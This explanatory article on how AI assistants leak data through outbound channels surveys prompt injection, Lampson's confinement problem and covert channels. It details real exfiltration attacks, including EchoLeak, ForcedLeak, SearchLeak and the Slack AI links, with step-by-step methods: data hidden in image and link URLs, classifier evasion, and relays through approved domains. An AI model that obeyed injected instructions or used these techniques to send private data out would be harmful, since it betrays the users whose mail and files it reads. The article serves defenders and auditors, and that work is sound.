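# What Counts as an Outbound Channel When Judging an AI Assistant's Risk of Leaking Data

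## What an outbound channel is and why assistants are thought to have none

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests using a large language model (LLM), which produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Many assistants also read their users' mail and files, search the web and run code. An outbound channel is any way an assistant's actions or output can change something an outsider can observe. Sending an email is an obvious example. Requesting a web page is a less obvious one, because whoever runs the website can see that the request arrived and which address it named.

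Security researchers call it exfiltration when private data is passed to someone not entitled to it. An assistant can only exfiltrate data if it has an outbound channel, so people who build, buy or audit assistants have good reason to look for one. An assistant may still have one without a tool that sends messages, but people often look for such a tool, find none, and conclude that the data has no way out.

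### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

Someone can steal data through an assistant without being its user. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of software that scores job applications. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so.

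Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, whatever the text contains. David C explains that an LLM has no comparable boundary because it receives one run of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix, and the advice to designers is to use ordinary, non-LLM code to limit what the system can do.

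The hidden instructions can arrive in a web page, an email, a shared document or the output of a tool. Microsoft (2025) notes that attackers sometimes use white text on a white background, but that a plain text file works too. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user talks a model into breaking its own rules. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a matter of embarrassing output.

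*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) also names the combination that makes the attack dangerous to private data. A system has the lethal trifecta when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The untrusted content supplies the instructions, the private data is their target, and external communication gets the data to the attacker. This particular theft fails if any of the three is missing.

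An assistant without private data is often of little use, and untrusted content is hard to keep out of one that reads email, since anybody can send an email. Willison (2026), in a running record of such attacks, considers the ways for data to get out generally the easiest of the three to remove. Vendors seem to agree. Willison listed fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from ChatGPT to Slack, and the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken.

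Yet Willison also calls the ways a tool might communicate externally "almost limitless". The two judgements are barely compatible. A vendor can close a known route in its own product, but a user who connects tools from several suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking assistants to other services, may open a route that none of the suppliers knows about.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) splits the requirements more finely. It concerns models that carry a hidden malicious policy from training, and it writes the conditions for a successful theft as a conjunction:

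S ∧ T ∧ A ∧ E ∧ R

S is access to a secret, T is the activation of the trigger, A is authority to propose or carry out an action, E is an allowed path out, and R is an adversary able to receive or decode the result. The sign ∧ means "and", so a leak requires all five conditions. The formula also applies to prompt injection if T is the moment the assistant reads the planted text. It is useful here because it separates E from R. A path out of the system is dangerous only if an adversary can observe the far end, which can happen even when the path looks closed.

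### A requested address is also a message

Most of the routes in dispute involve a web address, or URL. Here is a harmless one:

`https://www.example.com/weather/today?city=Leeds#evening`

Berners-Lee (2005), in *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, the standard for the syntax of such addresses, divides them into five parts.

| Part | In the example | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Tells the browser which protocol to use |
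| Authority | `www.example.com` | Names the server; the browser normally looks it up in DNS, the system that turns domain names into numerical addresses |
| Path | `/weather/today` | Goes to the server |
| Query | `city=Leeds` | Goes to the server |
| Fragment | `evening` | Stays in the browser, which uses it to find a place on the page |

To get the forecast, the browser must first send the word "Leeds" to whoever runs the server. A program that writes its own addresses can replace the city name with any text. It can also put text in the path or in the part of the domain name before `example.com`, and can encode the text so that it looks like a meaningless string. The page does not have to exist, because a server that answers "not found" has still received the request.

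The server will probably keep a copy of the request as well. The HTTP standard, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), classes GET, the ordinary page request, as "safe", or essentially read-only, but notes that most servers record every request in an access log, whatever the method. The standard also warns against putting sensitive information in an address, because addresses are "intended to be shared, not secured". It singles out software that builds addresses from information a user has supplied, as an assistant does when it composes a search or fills in a query.

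OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an attacker who gets an assistant to load a URL containing private data can read that data in the server's log. The user may not notice, because the software can make the request in the background while loading an image or previewing a link, and the text of the conversation may show no sign of the leak.

### Four questions that identify a channel

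The definition at the head of this section turns on what an outsider can observe, and says nothing about what a tool's makers intended. To apply it to a particular feature, an auditor needs to know four things:

- What carries the data?
- What triggers the transfer?
- Whose machine makes the request?
- What does the outsider see?

Microsoft gives four examples of exfiltration techniques that researchers have demonstrated or that tools make possible. The table puts the questions to each.

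| Feature | Carrier | Trigger | Machine | What the outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a reply | The image's address | The browser displays the reply | The user's | The address, in a server log |
| Link in a reply | The link's address | The user clicks | The user's | The address, in a server log |
| Tool that writes to a public code repository | The text it writes | The assistant calls the tool | The tool operator's | The text, on a public page |
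| Tool whose use is noticeable from outside | The choice to call it or not | The assistant's choice | The tool operator's | Whether a call took place |

Which machine makes the request determines which defences apply. A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a rule a website gives the browser about where it may load images, scripts and other resources from. It does not restrict requests that the vendor's own server makes. A company firewall can stop traffic from the company's laptops, but not the requests an assistant sends from a data centre elsewhere to fetch a page.

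Outbound channels can be automatic or click-dependent. An automatic channel, also called zero-click, carries data without further action by the user. The standard example is an image that the chat window loads by itself. A click-dependent channel carries data only when a person clicks or opens something. Automatic channels are more severe because the user has no chance to intervene.

Whether a link needs a click to send a request depends on the software that displays it. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch links automatically to show a title and thumbnail, a feature known as a link preview or unfurling. PromptArmor, a security firm, points out that a preview makes the same kind of network request as a click. A link in the same assistant reply can therefore require a click in a browser window but trigger a request automatically in a messaging app, so an auditor has to classify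 the assistant together with the software that displays its replies.

Requiring a click does not make a channel safe either, because people click on links, especially ones their own assistant offers. Warnings help somewhat, but OpenAI observes that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

### Lampson's confinement problem

This problem is half a century older than AI assistants. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program, the service, that belongs to somebody else. Access controls can limit the service to the data the customer has handed over, but they cannot stop it from passing that data on. Lampson called the task of preventing this the confinement problem. He noted that leaks are harder to detect than errors, because an error leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence,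 while a leak generally leaves no sign.

Lampson's service leaks data to its owner. An assistant under prompt injection is similar, except that it leaks data to a stranger whose text it happened to read, so an honest vendor is no protection.

Lampson listed seven possible leaks and sorted the channels they use into kinds:

- **Storage channels** use anything the service can alter and an unconfined program can inspect, now or later. The service may remember the data until its owner calls, write it to a permanent file in the owner's directory, leave it in a temporary file, or pass a message to another running program.
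- **Legitimate channels** exist for a proper purpose and carry something extra. The service's owner must receive a copy of the bill, so the service can encode data in the amount charged. A strict format for bills cuts this down to a few bits or tens of bits, but getting to zero takes much more.
- **Covert channels** were never meant to carry information. The service can vary how heavily it uses the processor or the disk, and another program on the same computer can measure the slowdown. The signal is noisy, but a suitable encoding gets the message through as long as the effect is not zero.

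(Later writers usually count storage channels as covert too.)

In one of the storage examples, the service can leak data even though it has permission only to read. Suppose the computer prevents anyone from writing to a file while someone else is reading it. The service sends one bit by either opening a file or leaving it closed. The service's owner receives the bit by trying to write to the same file, which fails if the service has it open. With two more files to keep time, the service can send a stream of bits.

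Lampson's simplest sufficient rule for confining a program was total isolation, meaning that the program calls no other program. He considered this quite impractical because it also rules out routine requests to the operating system, which can leak data. A weaker rule lets the program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. For legitimate and covert channels he added masking, under which the customer, not the service, determines what goes into the channel. The operating system must then enforce the customer's choice, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. If that would take too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much leaks instead.

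All of this presupposes a list of the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would identify every one in a system of even moderate complexity. He thought their number was finite but surprisingly large, and he offered his own examples as the full range he had been able to think of. Later researchers developed methods for finding channels, which the section on listing an assistant's channels covers.

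Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, extends the problem to assistants that act on their own. An agent is useful because it may communicate, but every permitted message can carry hidden data in its wording, spacing, size or timing. An agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent, so Metere's realistic goal is to make the channel too narrow to be worth using, not to eliminate leakage. A 128-bit encryption key would take 128 yes-or-no signals to send, but in base64, which packs six bits into each character, it takes only 22 characters and fits easily in a single web address.

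### A modern list of return channels

McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, offers a classification made for incident reports on LLM systems. It breaks an attack into seven components. Five belong to the planted text: its innocent-looking cover, its concealment, the break from the earlier instructions, the escalation of privilege and the payload. The remaining two describe the surroundings, namely how the text got in and how results get out. McHugh calls the way out the return channel and allows it seven values:

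- **Inline output**, when the attacker simply reads the assistant's reply.
- **HTTP or HTTPS requests**, with data in the address.
- **DNS lookups**, with data in the domain name.
- **Email** to the attacker.
- **Collaboration platforms**, where the assistant publishes data in, say, a comment on a public software project.
- **User-mediated links**, which the victim clicks.
- **Null**, when the attack needs no way out.

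The null value shows that closing outbound channels does not stop every attack. McHugh's example is malware with embedded text that tried to make AI analysis tools declare it harmless. If it had worked, the attacker would have benefited without receiving any data. Inline output matters mostly when the attacker is also the user, because someone who plants instructions in an email cannot normally see the reply that the victim gets.

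The scheme is rather coarse as a checklist for a particular product. "User" names a trigger and "HTTP" names a means of transport, so a clicked link fits both. The HTTP entry covers both an image that the user's browser loads and a page that the vendor's server fetches, although these need different defences. The scheme also has no separate value for hidden signals, whereas *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* includes data concealed in ordinary output as a possible channel, along with search queries and shell commands. McHugh wanted to let analysts label and compare attacks that have already been found, and a short list makes that easier. Someone who wants to know whether a new assistant can leak data should also ask the four questions about every feature.

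### Four mistaken inferences

Each of the usual arguments that an assistant has no outbound channel relies on a premise that nobody has stated or checked, though its stated premises may well be true.

The lack of a send tool does not show that an assistant cannot send data, because other software may act on its output. For example, a browser may load an image from a reply that the assistant wrote without calling any tool. A tool with another name may also be able to send data, as a calendar tool can if it can invite an outsider to a meeting. To show that an assistant cannot send data, one would have to show that neither its tools nor the software handling its output can produce an effect that an outsider can observe.

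A read-only tool can still send data out, even though it can't change the remote record, because each request to read is a message to whoever runs the server. Lampson's file example shows the same thing without a network. Reading leaks nothing when no outsider can observe it, as when an assistant searches files on an isolated machine. On the open web outsiders can observe it, and OpenAI accounts for this by checking whether its Deep Research tool's searches and page visits would pass information from the conversation to a third party.

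An assistant can leak data even if its code runs offline, though offline execution is one reason assistants are thought to have no outbound channel. Many assistants run code in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. Even perfect isolation covers only the sandbox. The results return to the conversation, and from there they can leave through an image, a link or another tool. "Offline" may also mean only that the sandbox blocks web traffic. DNS lookups pass through many controls that block HTTP, as McHugh notes, and a leak in ChatGPT used that route (discussed in the later section on sandboxes).

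Contacting only approved sites does not ensure that only approved parties receive data. An allow-list, a list of the only destinations a system may contact, restricts where a request goes but not who can read the result. An attacker may be a customer of a large approved site, with an account or a form on its domain, and Willison has recorded several such attacks. Approved sites may also redirect visitors elsewhere, so a check on the first address alone can miss the real destination, as OpenAI warns. Berners-Lee noted in 2005 that the ownership of a domain name may change over time, and an allow-list that nobody revises will still include the name after a stranger has bought it.

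## Images that the chat window loads by itself

A language model writes only text, yet chat programs show its replies with headings, tables and pictures. The model gets these effects by writing Markdown, a notation that marks layout with ordinary punctuation. This line produces a picture:

`![Map of Leeds](https://www.example.com/maps/leeds.png)`

The exclamation mark signals to the chat program that an image follows. The square brackets hold a description of the image, and the round brackets hold the address of its file. The model can write all of this without having been given the image, and even if the image doesn't exist.

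### From a line of text to a server log

Several programs handle the line before anything leaves the user's device:

1. The model writes the line as part of its reply.
2. The chat program converts the Markdown into HTML, the language of web pages. The line becomes an image tag, `<img src="https://www.example.com/maps/leeds.png">`.
3. The user's browser reads the tag and immediately requests the file from `www.example.com`, as it would for a picture on any web page.
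4. The server records the request in its log, usually with the address, the time and the network address of the device, and then returns the picture or an error.

An attacker can steal data this way by using prompt injection to make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and includes private data in the path or query. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log.

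Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the attack on Anthropic's assistant Claude in 2023. *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he hid instructions in the middle of a text file that otherwise held a short biography of Albert Einstein. When a user uploaded the file and asked about it, Claude's reply included an image whose address contained a summary of the earlier conversation.

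The model has no network connection of its own and calls no tool. It only writes a line of text. The user's browser then contacts the attacker's server without the user choosing to, because it loads this image like any other and has no way to detect that the address contains private data. A record of the assistant's tool calls therefore shows nothing unusual, and a setting that requires the user's approval before the assistant sends a message is never triggered.

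### The repairs of 2023

Rehberger had already reported the problem to OpenAI in early 2023, as he recounts in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He emailed the company because it had no reward programme for such reports at the time, and it showed little interest. He also reported the problem to Microsoft, whose search engine assistant, Bing Chat, had the same flaw. In May 2023 Microsoft added a Content Security Policy that generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images.

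Anthropic fixed the flaw differently. Rehberger reported it in Claude on 12 July 2023, Anthropic confirmed it on 18 July, and the case closed on 26 July. As far as he could tell, Claude's chat window no longer displayed Markdown images automatically and instead offered a "Show Image" button. The channel still existed, but it now required a click. Embrace The Red calls the fix imperfect but good enough to stop the automatic version of the attack.

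OpenAI followed in December 2023 by having ChatGPT's web page check with an OpenAI server that an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, called this "half-baked" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside domains. He expected attackers to get data past the check by hiding it in subdomains or file names. The check was also missing from the iPhone app.

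Willison's doubts were largely justified. OpenAI did not explain how it decided whether an address was safe, but Rehberger worked out parts of the procedure and found ways around it, some of which he presented at the Black Hat Europe conference in 2024. He also found that the macOS app, like the iPhone app, lacked the check. Around August 2025, OpenAI added more measures that stopped the attacks he had published. It has since explained that it compares addresses with its own index of the public web (see the section on web pages and searches).

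The mobile apps were exposed because the check ran in the software that displayed the reply. Each new app has to call the check itself, and Embrace The Red warns that some OpenAI developers may not know it exists. A CSP has a similar limit because browsers enforce it, and an app that displays replies with its own code has no browser to do so. As a result, the same reply can leak data on one device but not on another.

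### How a Content Security Policy works

A website sends its CSP in a header, a line of text that reaches the browser ahead of the page. The part of the policy that governs images has the name `img-src`:

`Content-Security-Policy: img-src 'self' https://images.example.com https://*.example.net`

Under this policy, the browser may load images from the website itself, from `images.example.com` and from any subdomain of `example.net`. It checks each image address against this list before making a request. If the address does not match, the browser doesn't send the request, so nothing appears in the attacker's log.

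A CSP has an advantage over telling the model not to leak data or searching its replies for suspicious text, because the browser applies the rule after the model has written its reply, and nothing in the reply can change the header. Even an attacker who fully controls what the model writes can still fail to get an image request to an unapproved server.

Like any allow-list, however, the policy checks only the destination. A vendor that approves a domain is therefore trusting everyone who runs a service there while the domain stays on the list.

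### EchoLeak: an approved server that fetched outside pages

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail, files and chats. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a check for a send tool would have found nothing. Researchers at Aim Labs still got data out of it by sending an employee one email. Their report, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), explains how they got past each of Microsoft's defences.

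The email first had to pass a classifier, a program that scans incoming text for prompt injection. The researchers got it through by phrasing the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioning an AI or an assistant. The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that led Copilot to retrieve it. To make that more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that appeared to cover many workplace topics. The attack was "zero-click" in the sense that the employee did nothing beyond ordinary use of Copilot, but it still depended on that use.

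The researchers next had to get past a filter that removed links and images pointing outside the organisation from Copilot's replies. The filter did not recognise one form of Markdown link, in which the address stands on a separate line. This form let the researchers place a working link in a reply, but the employee would have had to click on it. They then used the same form for an image, which needs no click.

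The CSP then blocked the browser from contacting the researchers' server, so they searched the approved domains for a service that would contact it for them. A SharePoint address worked, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. An address belonging to Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, worked without an invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, which the policy allowed. The request contained a second address, on the researchers' server. Microsoft's machine fetched that address, and the browser's policy did not apply to requests from Microsoft's machine.

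Microsoft had assumed that a request to a Microsoft server would end there. The approved list that Ravia published depended heavily on that assumption. Eleven of its 29 distinct entries cover every subdomain of a domain, including all of `sharepoint.com`, where an attacker can have their own site, and all of `bing.com`.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft had begun repairs by April and completed a fix on its own servers in May. It published an advisory on 11 June, under the identifier CVE-2025-32711, and Aim Labs published its research the same day. Microsoft said customers did not need to act and it had no evidence of real attacks. The Next Web reports the flaw's severity as 9.3 on CVSS, the standard scale from 0 to 10.

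Ravia does not describe the fix, but Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft now removes embedded images and links of the overlooked form from outside content before Copilot reads it, and that it reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's external communications. Removing them from incoming text is only a partial defence, because an attacker can describe an image address in plain words and have the model compose it. The display software therefore still needs its own defence.

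### ForcedLeak: an approved domain that had expired

Salesforce sells software for managing customers, and its Agentforce product adds AI agents that answer employees' questions about those customers. In September 2025, Sasi Levi and the security firm Noma published ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce that Willison summarises. The attacker's instructions arrived through Web-to-Lead, a feature that saves submissions from a form on a company's public website as records of possible customers, or leads. Anyone who filled in the form could therefore write text that the agent would later read.

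When an employee asked the agent about the planted lead, the agent collected other leads' email addresses and put them in an image URL. Salesforce had a Content Security Policy (CSP) to block requests to unapproved domains, but the policy still approved a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers registered that domain, so the browser sent the data to their server when it loaded the image.

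The mistake was to assume that an approved domain would keep the same owner. The policy stopped working when Salesforce's registration of the domain lapsed, which required no change to Salesforce's product. The same list would have passed a test made before the lapse.

Salesforce first reviewed and corrected the policy, then added Trusted URLs, which prevents the agent from producing links to domains that the customer has not approved. This also covers links that a person clicks, which `img-src` does not restrict. But it is still an allow-list, so somebody has to remove domains from it when they change owners.

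### Superhuman: an approved domain where anyone can open a form

The email program Superhuman has an AI feature that summarises a user's recent mail. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed that instructions in a single incoming email could make the feature pass on the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages. The data left through a Markdown image with an address on `docs.google.com`, which Superhuman's CSP allowed.

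Google still owned that domain, and its server did not forward the request to anyone. But the domain also hosted Google Forms, where anyone can create a questionnaire and read the answers. As Willison explains, Google Forms saves data that arrives in an ordinary GET request, which is the kind of request a browser makes when it loads an image. When the browser tried to load the image, it submitted the data to the attacker's form, so the attacker did not need a server.

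Superhuman had in effect assumed that only Google could read what reached a Google domain. The HTTP standard may encourage this assumption because it classes GET requests as essentially read-only, but servers can ignore that expectation. Willison traces the cause to the single rule that allowed images from that domain. Superhuman issued a fix, and he credits the company with treating the report as a high-priority incident.

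A reviewer could have found the problem in Salesforce's list by looking up who owned each domain. The same lookup would not have revealed the problems in Superhuman's and Microsoft's lists, because the expected companies owned those domains. The reviewer would have needed to know what every service on each domain does with a request, and large companies run many services.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak: Bing as the relay

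*SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes another attack that exploited Copilot's approved list, this time through a different entry. The security firm Varonis made the attack public in June 2026. It affected Copilot's Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, calendars and files. The attacker sent the victim a link to the genuine Microsoft search page. The link's query contained text that Copilot treated as instructions, so one click was enough to start a search of the victim's mailbox.

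Copilot then wrote an image tag with the results in the address. Microsoft's defence against this wrapped the reply in a block that browsers display as plain text. But Copilot's replies appear on the screen as the model writes them, and the wrapping happened only at the end, after the browser had processed the image tag and made the request. Taler calls this a race condition, meaning the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

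The request went to Bing, which the CSP allowed. When someone searches Bing using a picture's address, Bing's server fetches the picture to analyse it. Here the address pointed to the attacker's machine and contained the stolen data, so Bing's server sent the data to the attacker when it requested the picture. In the demonstration the data was an email's subject line, which can be valuable on its own because many services put security codes there.

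News reports accurately described SearchLeak as a one-click attack, but the click was only needed to deliver the instructions. The image then sent the data out without further action by the victim, so the outbound channel was automatic. An auditor who recorded the channel as click-dependent would underestimate its risk, because someone else might find a way to deliver the instructions without a click.

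That happened within months. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reports three zero-click ways of taking data from Copilot, all starting with an email. Cato AI Labs, the team that found EchoLeak, discovered them. The team took its current name after the security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the research, explains that the employee did not need to open the email because Copilot came across it while handling an ordinary request.

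One of the three routes used images. The browser loaded a picture from Copilot's reply, and Bing's server passed the data to an outside machine. Antipov notes that this resembles SearchLeak, which needed at least one click. Later sections cover the other two routes, through generated files and through Copilot's code sandbox.

Bing could still relay data from Copilot a few weeks after Microsoft patched SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). Varonis wrote in June that the patch was in place, and Cato sent its reports between 29 July and 20 August. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives 15 November as the date of the fix for the Bing route, at least 87 days after Cato reported it. Either Microsoft had closed SearchLeak at another point in the chain, such as the search link or the late wrapping, or it had closed only one of the ways to make Bing fetch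 an outside address.

Taler reports that Microsoft patched the flaw but does not say what the company changed. For the image route in ReLeak, Faisal says the fix was on Microsoft's servers and customers had nothing to install, but neither he nor Antipov describes it. The details matter to customers because, if Microsoft only stopped Bing from fetching addresses on behalf of Copilot's replies, other approved domains might still do so. If it stopped Copilot from displaying outside images at all, those domains matter much less.

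The severity ratings offer little help. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical but scored it only 6.5, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. When ReLeak became public, Antipov could not confirm a score for its image route. Cato knew of no affected customers, so the evidence for ReLeak, like that for EchoLeak, shows only what an attacker could have done.

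Even so, Microsoft had a fairly clear warning. `bing.com` was on the list that Ravia published in 2025, and EchoLeak had shown that an approved server might fetch outside addresses. Checking the remaining entries for the same behaviour would have been slow, since Ravia describes the researchers' own search through the domains as tedious. Such checks are probably becoming easier. Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases for ReLeak, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempt. Attackers can use agents in the same way, so a vendor can't assume that they won't find an entry it has overlooked.

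### Choosing among the repairs

Vendors have four main ways to deal with images from outside servers.

| Repair | What can still leak through an image | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Load no remote images | Nothing, if the block has no gaps | Pictures from the web |
| Require a click | Everything in the address, once the user clicks | Some convenience |
| Allow-list of image sources | Data sent to an approved server that forwards it or lets outsiders read it | Pictures from other sites |
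| Proxy, a vendor's server that fetches images for the user | Everything in the address, unless the proxy refuses the request | Very little |

Loading no remote images is the safest choice, but much depends on where the vendor blocks them. A filter that searches the reply for images has to recognise every way of writing one, and EchoLeak used a form that Microsoft's filter missed. The filter also has to act before the browser requests the image, which Microsoft's wrapping failed to do in SearchLeak. Taler therefore advises vendors to clean replies at the moment of display. A chat program that cannot turn Markdown into images avoids both problems, as does a CSP that approves no outside source. Either can still allow pictures, such as a chart the assistant has drawn, if they are sent inside the page so that the browser doesn't have to request them.

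Search and shopping assistants may need to show images from the web. Requiring a click before an image loads is a small change that keeps the images available and prevents data from being stolen without any action by the user. But the user has little basis for deciding whether to click. A "Show Image" button looks the same whether the image is harmless or would leak data, and hidden instructions can make the model present the image as something the user asked for. Displaying the full address would help only a little, because harmless image addresses often contain long meaningless strings too.

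An allow-list suits a product that needs pictures from a few known places. Its safety depends on the worst entry, so a short list of narrow entries is much better than a long list of whole domains. The ideal entry is a server that holds only files the vendor has put there, with no customer accounts and no feature that accepts another address. CSP also lets a vendor approve a single folder instead of a whole domain, although browsers ignore the folder restriction after a redirect. Taler advises treating any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible way for data to leak, which covers the fault behind both EchoLeak and SearchLeak. That advice would not have caught the expired domain or the Google form, so the reviewer also has to check who owns each domain and who can read the data sent there.

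Reddy and Gujral list an image proxy, alongside a strict CSP, among the controls that block automatic image loading. A proxy hides the user's network address from the outside server, but if it fetches any URL the model writes, that server still receives the full URL, including any data in it. Teams and Bing accidentally acted as proxies of this kind. To protect data, the proxy must refuse URLs that the model could have composed from private information. OpenAI later tried to do this by checking URLs against a web index, but a small leak remains because the model can still convey information through its choice of known URLs.

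The case for blocking all remote images seems strong for an assistant that reads confidential mail. The other fixes rely on the user's judgement, the behaviour of other companies' servers or a difficult decision about each address, and most such assistants can do their work without remote images. Even with images blocked, the model can still write the address as a link, as it did in the first version of EchoLeak, and the data leaks if the employee clicks it.

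## Links that people click and links that apps preview

A link in an assistant's reply can hold the same private data as an image address, but the data stays put until somebody opens the link. Markdown writes the two almost identically, except that a link has no exclamation mark:

`[Forecast for Leeds](https://www.example.com/weather/today?city=Leeds)`

The reader sees only the words in square brackets. Clicking them sends the address to the server. A policy on images does not stop this, because the browser is opening a new page.

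### Slack AI and the false login link

In August 2024 PromptArmor showed how such a link could take data out of Slack AI, a feature of the workplace messaging app Slack that answers questions using messages the user can read. Willison (2024) describes the example in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*. An employee keeps an API key, which works like a password between programs, in a private channel. The attacker posts instructions for Slack AI in a public channel of the same workspace. When the employee later asks Slack AI for the key, it finds both messages and replies with what looks like an error and a link for logging in again. The link's address contains the key, so clicking the link sends the key to the attacker.

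PromptArmor's *Data exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* points out that the attacker doesn't need access to the private channel and the employee doesn't need to have joined the public one. From 14 August 2024, Slack AI also read uploaded documents and Google Drive files, which gave attackers more places to hide instructions.

Slack replied that all members of a workspace can search messages in public channels, and that this was "intended behavior". The reply reasonably explains who may read the attacker's message, but it does not address the link that carries the key out of the workspace. Willison took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the problem. Slack now lists URL filtering and measures against prompt injection among the safeguards for its AI features.

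The secret is already in the link's address, so the leak is complete before any page appears. In ordinary phishing, the victim usually clicks a link and then types a password into a fake page. The usual advice to inspect a page before entering anything therefore comes too late for this kind of leak. Checking the address before clicking is not reliable either, since an attacker can encode the data or hide it in characters that the screen doesn't show.

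### Does a leak that needs a click count as a flaw?

A clickable link is an outbound channel by the definition used here, but vendors still have to decide whether to spend effort on closing it. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes how Google and Microsoft responded to the security firm's reports in autumn 2025.

Checkmarx told Google on 5 October that hidden instructions could make Gemini, Google's assistant, offer a link with private data in its address. Google closed the report four days later with the status "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". In its letter, however, Google said the risk was not severe enough to file with a product team as a security bug, which would have started a process of monitoring and escalation. It also placed the report outside its reward programme, which covers problems that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of users' data.

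Gemini does not display images from outside addresses, which prevents the automatic version of the leak, and it removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service has already flagged as malicious. Checkmarx objected that an attacker can register a new domain that Safe Browsing has not yet flagged. It still called Google's response acceptable, provided that somebody warns users about the risk, which they now have to manage themselves.

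Checkmarx's 15 October report to Microsoft concerned an automatic leak, in which Copilot Chat loaded an image and sent out an API key from a developer's working environment. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. Checkmarx reasoned that if Microsoft wouldn't fix the automatic leak, it was unlikely to fix one that needs a click. That is a sensible guess, but Microsoft's letter contains no decision on clickable links.

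Microsoft's reasons were that the attack needed multiple user actions outside the default settings, that it did not work reliably in every environment, and that the product displayed warnings. Microsoft also appealed to a principle it calls Workplace Trust, under which users review and trust the code they choose to run. That principle fits poorly with Checkmarx's account, in which the agent only has to rely on an online resource that the attacker controls, such as an article. A developer who has checked a project's code has not checked every article the agent may read. The attack's unreliability is a better argument, but it is weaker against an attacker who can plant the same text in many places and needs it to work only once. Microsoft did pass the report to its engineers to look for ways to make the behaviour more visible to users.

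Google's two reasons should be judged separately. Complete prevention is probably infeasible for a general assistant, because people expect it to link to any site on the web, and an allow-list like the one Salesforce adopted for Agentforce would remove most of those links. But a vendor can still reduce the risk without blocking every link. According to Gend's *AI agent link safety*, a company guide to OpenAI's measures, OpenAI warns users before they open a link that it has not verified, though such warnings are imperfect.

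The argument about severity depends largely on how often people would click, and neither Google nor Checkmarx offered a figure. Google can fairly say that requiring a click makes each attempt less likely to succeed. But when an attempt works, the attacker receives as much data as an image would have carried. The case for a fix is therefore stronger for an assistant that reads a company's mail than for one that has access only to the current conversation.

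Vendors have fixed some leaks that begin with a click. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that Atlassian, a project management software company, fixed a flaw that let one crafted link make its Rovo assistant leak company data. In the same month, The Hacker News (2026) described three flaws in Microsoft's Copilot Personal that could let a single click silently pull data from connected apps. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* adds that Microsoft patched its own servers to fix the chain of flaws, which the security firm Varonis had named CoSnitch.

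These cases contradict Google's refusal less directly than they seem to. In RovoBlast and CoSnitch, as in SearchLeak, the victim's click started the attack and the assistant did the rest, whereas in the Gemini case the click itself sends the data.

When a vendor refuses to fix a leak, the buyer knows that the channel is still open. Google's decision reflects where the leak ranks among Google's priorities. A hospital or law firm may rank it differently, but it has to list the channel either way.

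### How a preview removes the click

Messaging apps that show link previews request the linked page when a message arrives, without anyone clicking. If an assistant under prompt injection wrote the link, that request sends the data in the link to the attacker, possibly before anyone has read the message.

Johann Rehberger described this route for Slack in 2024 in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, published on Embrace The Red. He posted a link to his own website through a webhook, an address that programs use to post messages into Slack, and the site's log recorded a visit from a program that identified itself as Slackbot-LinkExpanding. A day after writing about the clickable link in Slack AI, Willison (2024) wrote in a post with the same title as Rehberger's that he hadn't thought of this kind of leak before.

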